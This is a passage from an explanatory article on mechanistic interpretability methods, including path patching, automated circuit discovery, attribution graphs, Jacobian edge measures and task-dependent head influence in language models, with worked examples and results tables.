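| Nowhere | 2 | 7 |
| Only to C | 2 | 6 |
| Only to B | 0 | 1 |
| To both | 0 | 0 |

A's direct influence on C is therefore 1, its influence through B is 6, and its total influence is 7. Ordinary patching would give only the total. The total can be zero even when both connections are real. If $C = A - 0.5B$, the direct route adds 1 to C and the route through B subtracts 1, so changing A along both routes leaves C at 0.

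This separation is possible in a transformer because a component's input is the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* explains. To patch the connection from A to B, the researcher changes one term in B's input and leaves every other component's input alone:

$$x_B' = x_B - out_A^{clean} + out_A^{corrupted}$$

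An attention head uses its input three times, for its query, key and value, so an edge into a head can be split into three.

The researcher can then measure the response at B itself or at the model's output. A change at B shows that A influences B, while a change at the output shows that this influence matters for the task. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) measures the response at the output. In its task, the model must complete a date range with a year later than the starting year. The corrupted prompts start in a year ending in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the start now favours nearly every year. The researchers corrupted only what the layer 10 MLP sends directly to the output, so they could attribute the resulting errors to that MLP rather than to later components.

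### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method from single connections to complete routes from input to output in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). Each hypothesis in their framework lists the routes that matter for some behaviour. To test it, they send a different text along all the other routes and measure how much the model's output changes. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

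They tried this on the standard explanation of induction, the continuation of repeated text. If "Nathan" has occurred earlier and the model now reads "N", it should predict "athan". According to the explanation, a head in an early layer records at the position of "athan" that "N" came before it. A later induction head at the second "N" uses this record to attend to "athan" and copies it into the prediction.

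In a two-layer model without MLPs, the routes in this explanation accounted for only 28.2 percent of the induction heads' effect on the prediction error, where 0 percent means that the explanation does no better than ignoring those heads. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added routes that carry a token to the induction heads through other first-layer heads, the figure rose to 48.6 percent. So an explanation can include the right components and still leave out about half of the connections among them.

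The number of routes is a serious obstacle in larger models. Information can either pass through or skip each attention layer and each MLP, so each one doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) routes, even if we treat all the heads in a layer as one unit.

### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers first traced circuits by hand, one connection at a time. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, an algorithm that repeatedly patches connections and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reduces the work by removing unimportant components first. Its method then works backwards from the last layers and keeps a connection only if patching it pushes the model's performance below a threshold.

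According to *APP* (2025), circuits found with a threshold on performance can be noisy and may leave out components that lower the score of the right answer. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are such components. Later methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all connections, as attribution patching does for components. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls this edge attribution patching.

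### Anthropic's attribution graphs

A causal edge between two attention heads can still be hard to interpret, because one head may do many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore drew edges between sparse features in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They excluded the easiest prompts, on which the original was more than 80 percent confident.

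To study one prompt, they add the remaining errors back in as constants and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With these parts fixed, features influence one another linearly, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

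$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads that don't pass through another feature. An edge is therefore a direct influence on one prompt. If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes words starting with D, the edge is 2. The edges into a feature add up to its whole input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active.

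To calculate total influence, the researchers make all edge weights positive and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. They then multiply the weights along each route from one node to another and add the products. If A supplies half of B's input and B supplies 40 percent of C's, the route from A to C through B contributes 0.2.

One graph explains how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for their first letters, and those promote "DAG". A graph like this can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

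Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode later worked together to replicate and extend the method, according to the interpretability website Neuronpedia.

### What the replacement model leaves out

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graphs don't show why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show how the repeated "Aunt" led the model there. It therefore omits the mechanism of induction, which path patching into a head's query and key can find. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also omits how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer.

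The transcoder's errors are another gap. They appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace the computation back through them. In the largest transcoders, the normalised error was about 11.5 percent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for Haiku. In the graph for a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

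The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answered a question may therefore require knowing which features were inactive, and there are tens of millions of inactive features.

### How interventions check an attribution graph

The edges describe the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested them by changing features in the original model. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of features handles the final digits and another estimates the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the estimate. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The two sets seem to be separate, but the graph doesn't predict every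 answer.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the total influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs capture much of the real influence.

Two aspects of these experiments make success easier. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed during the interventions too, so the tests can't detect influence that works by changing attention. The intervention also adds a feature's output to the stream, and a direct edge measures how strongly the next feature responds to exactly that output, so direct edges are almost certain to pass and only effects two or more steps away really test the graph.

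Those effects are harder to predict. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original model shifted in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a set of detailed hypotheses, and its long paths need the most checking.

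### Weights filtered by co-activation

Part of the influence between two features depends on the prompt, because attention does. The part that passes straight through the residual stream has a fixed weight, $V_{ij}$, so these weights could form a single wiring diagram for all prompts. Most of that diagram would be hard to interpret, as in the ACETYLCHOLINE example, because many features with large weights between them are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant share of even the largest positive weights.

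Ameisen and colleagues filtered the weights with information of the kind that a functional graph contains:

$$V_{ij}^{filtered} = \frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $E$ is an average over many tokens, $i$ is the earlier feature and $j$ is the later one. The weight becomes zero if the features are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many more of the strongest connections made sense after this change.

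The filter also has drawbacks. It turns some tiny weights into strong connections merely because the features they connect are often active together. And if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter deletes a connection that has a large effect.

### Small changes and finite ones

*A Path Already Walked* suggests a measure of influence that doesn't require a replacement model. Let $J_{ba}(x)$ be the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every number in B's activation with respect to every number in A's, on input $x$. The strength of the edge is the average, over a set of inputs, of the sum of the squared entries:

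$$EC_{ab} = E_x\,\lVert J_{ba}(x) \rVert_F^2$$

If B has two numbers, $b_1 = 2a_1 + a_2$ and $b_2 = 3a_2$, the derivatives are 2, 1, 0 and 3, and the edge's strength is the sum of their squares, 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. This measures total influence if the components between A and B can respond to the change in A, and direct influence if they are held fixed.

The paper calls the measure a proxy because a derivative describes the response to an extremely small change, while a patch makes a finite one. Its example is a neuron in a gated MLP, a common type in recent models. The neuron's activation is $a = \phi(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ both depend on the input and $\phi$ acts as a gate. Suppose $\phi$ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If $g = -1$ and $u = 5$, the gate is closed and the activation is 0. Small changes to the input leave it at 0, so every derivative is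 0 and the neuron gets no incoming edge on this input. A patch that raises $g$ to 1 opens the gate and raises the activation to 5.

The proxy can also overstate a connection's strength. If B changes ten times as fast as A, the squared derivative is 100, even if A never varies by more than 0.01 on real text and so never moves B by more than 0.1. Squaring also removes the sign, so excitatory and inhibitory connections look the same. Averaging over many inputs helps with the closed gate, because the gate may be open on some of them, but it doesn't solve the other two problems.

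### The same heads under two instructions

All these methods give the edges for a particular set of prompts. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) asked whether the edges change when the model gets the same information but has to use it for a different task. They were inspired by research showing that the same brain regions interact differently in different tasks.

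Their prompts describe a small graph with three possible arrows, A→B, B→C and A→C, and state whether each is present. For the same graph, they vary only the instruction, which asks either whether both steps of the path from A through B to C are present or whether the direct arrow from A to C is. For the main comparison, they use graphs on which the two questions have opposite answers.

In each of five models, they studied three attention heads, H1 to H3 in order of depth, and the residual stream at one later layer. All measurements come from the last token of the prompt. For each of these sites they found the direction in which its activations differ most clearly between the two instructions, after removing one direction that separates true from false answers. They then pushed a head's output along its direction by $\delta = 2$ standard deviations, once forwards and once backwards, and measured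 the later site's position along its own direction, $z_j$. The influence of site $i$ on site $j$ is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

If the forward push moves the later site by 0.12 and the backward push moves it by −0.08, the influence is 0.2/4 = 0.05. If both pushes move it by 0.12, the influence is 0, even though the site responds. The components in between respond freely, so this value is the total influence, including any effect that passes through them. Four sites give six values, one for each pair of sites.

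They also measured each site's importance, which is how far mean ablation of the site lowers the logit difference.

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled H1's influence on H3, from 0.011 to 0.024. H1's influence on the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035, and its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to almost zero. The influences changed in the other models too, but not in the same way. For example, H2's influence on H3 was greater for the direct arrow in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the main change in Qwen3-14B and Falcon-H1-7B was that H2 influenced the residual stream less.

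### Does influence change more than importance?

To compare influence with importance, Mohapatra and Bassett treated the six influence values as a vector and calculated the angle between the vectors for the two questions. They did the same with the four importance values. An angle of 0 means the values have the same proportions for both questions, even if all of them are twice as large for one. The table gives the difference between the influence and importance angles, followed by both angles calculated from the three heads alone.

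| Model | Influence angle minus importance angle, all four sites | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2° | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.0° | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2° | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0.8° | 8.5° | 12.7° |

With all four sites, influence changed more than importance in every model. But the difference was below one degree in Falcon-H1-7B, and the confidence interval for Llama runs from 3.5 to 48.2 degrees.

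The comparison also depends on the residual stream, which accounts for at least 97.8 percent of the squared length of each importance vector. With one value so dominant, changes in the others barely affect the angle. In Gemma, the importance of the residual stream fell by more than half, from 8.04 to 3.31 logits, yet the importance angle was only about 4 degrees. When only the heads are compared, importance changed more than influence in two models and less in the other two, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The experiments support the claim that influence depends on the task, but not the general claim that it changes more than importance.

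The choice of sites matters too. The study follows three of Gemma's 672 attention heads and three of Qwen's 1,600. In the four models in the table, Mohapatra and Bassett looked for heads that separate true answers from false ones, then chose a trio whose removal harmed the answer. They chose the residual site because it separates the two instructions well. They used different prompts for these choices than for the final test, so the results aren't a product of chance selection. But these sites are the most likely to be involved in the task, and a typical pair of heads might change much less.

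### Changing the task from inside the model

Changing the question also changes the text, so the heads may only be responding to different words. To rule this out, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task without changing the prompt. In Gemma and Qwen, they calculated the average difference between the activations under two simpler instructions, to read Fact 1 or to read Fact 2, and added it to the residual stream before layer 12.

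After the edit, both models answered about Fact 2 even though the prompt still said "Fact 1". The edit, applied in both directions, switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts require different answers and left it unchanged on all 512 where they require the same answer. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

The heads changed along with the answers. The share of H3's response that depended on Fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. The pattern of influence also moved most of the way towards the one that the other instruction normally produces, with the squared distance falling by 93 percent in Gemma and 77 percent in Qwen. This is strong evidence that a component's influence depends on the model's internal state and not only on its weights.

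However, the heads did little to produce the new answer. Restoring H2 or H3 to its original output while leaving the edit in place reversed at most 1.6 percent of the change in the answer's score. The measured edges are real, but other components must do most of the computation that switched the answer.

### Predicting one head from another

If an edge measures influence, it should predict what happens after a new intervention. Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 in two directions and recorded the changes in H3, then combined these into a response map, a matrix that turns a change in H2 into a predicted change in H3:

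$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{b_k a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}$$

Here $a_k$ is the difference in H2 between the forward and backward push in direction $k$, and $b_k$ is the resulting difference in H3. They made one map with the task edit and one without it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted H3's response using either the map for the current state or the average of the two maps.

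In one dimension, the maps might be slopes of 0.4 and 0.1, with an average of 0.25. If H2 changes by 2, the first map predicts a response of 0.8 and the average predicts 0.5. If the model's state doesn't matter, the slopes should be equal, and the average should predict responses as well as the individual maps do.

It did worse in both models. The map for the current state reduced the mean squared error by 53.6 percent in Gemma and 5.0 percent in Qwen. A useful comparison for both maps is the simplest prediction, that H3 doesn't change.

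| Prediction | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No change in H3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the two maps | 39% | 85% |
| Map for the current state | 18% | 81% |

A map made for the same prompt and the same state leaves 18 percent of the error in Gemma but 81 percent in Qwen, so in Qwen it misses most of the response. One possible reason is that each map covers only two directions, and changing a fact may move H2 in other directions.

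The researchers made new maps for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that an edge measured on one prompt predicts anything on another. They name this as the next question. Comparing maps from different prompts with the same task would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the particular prompt.

In a final experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen to answer whether two arrows are both present, so the first arrow matters only if the second is there. When the arrow mattered, the same push to H2 produced a squared response in H3 that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it didn't. But for one of the two arrows in Gemma, the effect was slightly reversed once the researchers subtracted the effect of random pushes.

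### Cost and failures compared with correlation graphs

Interventions take more computation than correlations. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, of which 792 are in the same layer and can't influence each other. That leaves 9,504 possible edges.

| Method | Computation for GPT-2 small's heads |
|---|---|
| Correlation | One run per text covers all pairs, but many texts are necessary |
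| Total influence, by pushing each head both ways | 264 runs per prompt |
| Path patching, one edge at a time | 9,504 runs per pair of prompts, or 28,512 with separate queries, keys and values |
| Gradient estimate of every edge | About two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts |

Total influence takes less compute to measure than direct influence because a researcher can perturb one head and measure the response of every later head in the same run. Attribution graphs require a lot of compute up front to train a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one.

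The methods also fail in different ways. An intervention avoids the false edges that common causes create in a correlation graph, but it can force the model into a state that no text produces and so reveal a connection the model never uses, such as the large weights between features that are never active together. A measure of total influence can also miss a connection because of self-repair or because two routes cancel each other. Every causal edge depends on the direction and size chosen for the change, while computing a correlation requires neither choice.

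### Building both graphs on the same components

No study seems to have built both a functional graph and a graph of causal effects on the same components of a language model and compared their edges. The filtered weights come closest, but they merge the two kinds of information instead of comparing them. *A Path Already Walked* proposes but does not run a first benchmark with both graphs, on two or three model families and a fixed set of prompts.

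A good first experiment would use the attention heads of GPT-2 small, because researchers already know the model's indirect object identification circuit.

1. Record every head on a few thousand indirect object prompts and calculate the correlations and partial correlations between heads.
2. On other prompts of the same kind, measure the direct and total influence of each head on every later one. The replacement activations should come from the same set of prompts, so that both graphs reflect the same variation.
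3. Rank the 9,504 pairs by each measure and compare the rankings separately for each pair of layers. Otherwise, neighbouring layers might score high on both measures and create a misleading agreement.
4. Repeat everything with a second task.

If each graph keeps its 500 strongest edges, the two would share about 26 by chance, so sharing 200 would mean that correlations are a useful guide to where influence lies. The correlations of the 792 pairs within a layer show how strong an edge can become from common causes alone, which is a control that brain researchers don't have.

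The second task matters because of what Mohapatra and Bassett found. If a head's correlations shift along with its influence when the task changes, a functional graph could show which connections to test again. If the correlations stay the same while the influence shifts, a researcher who relied on them would miss the change.
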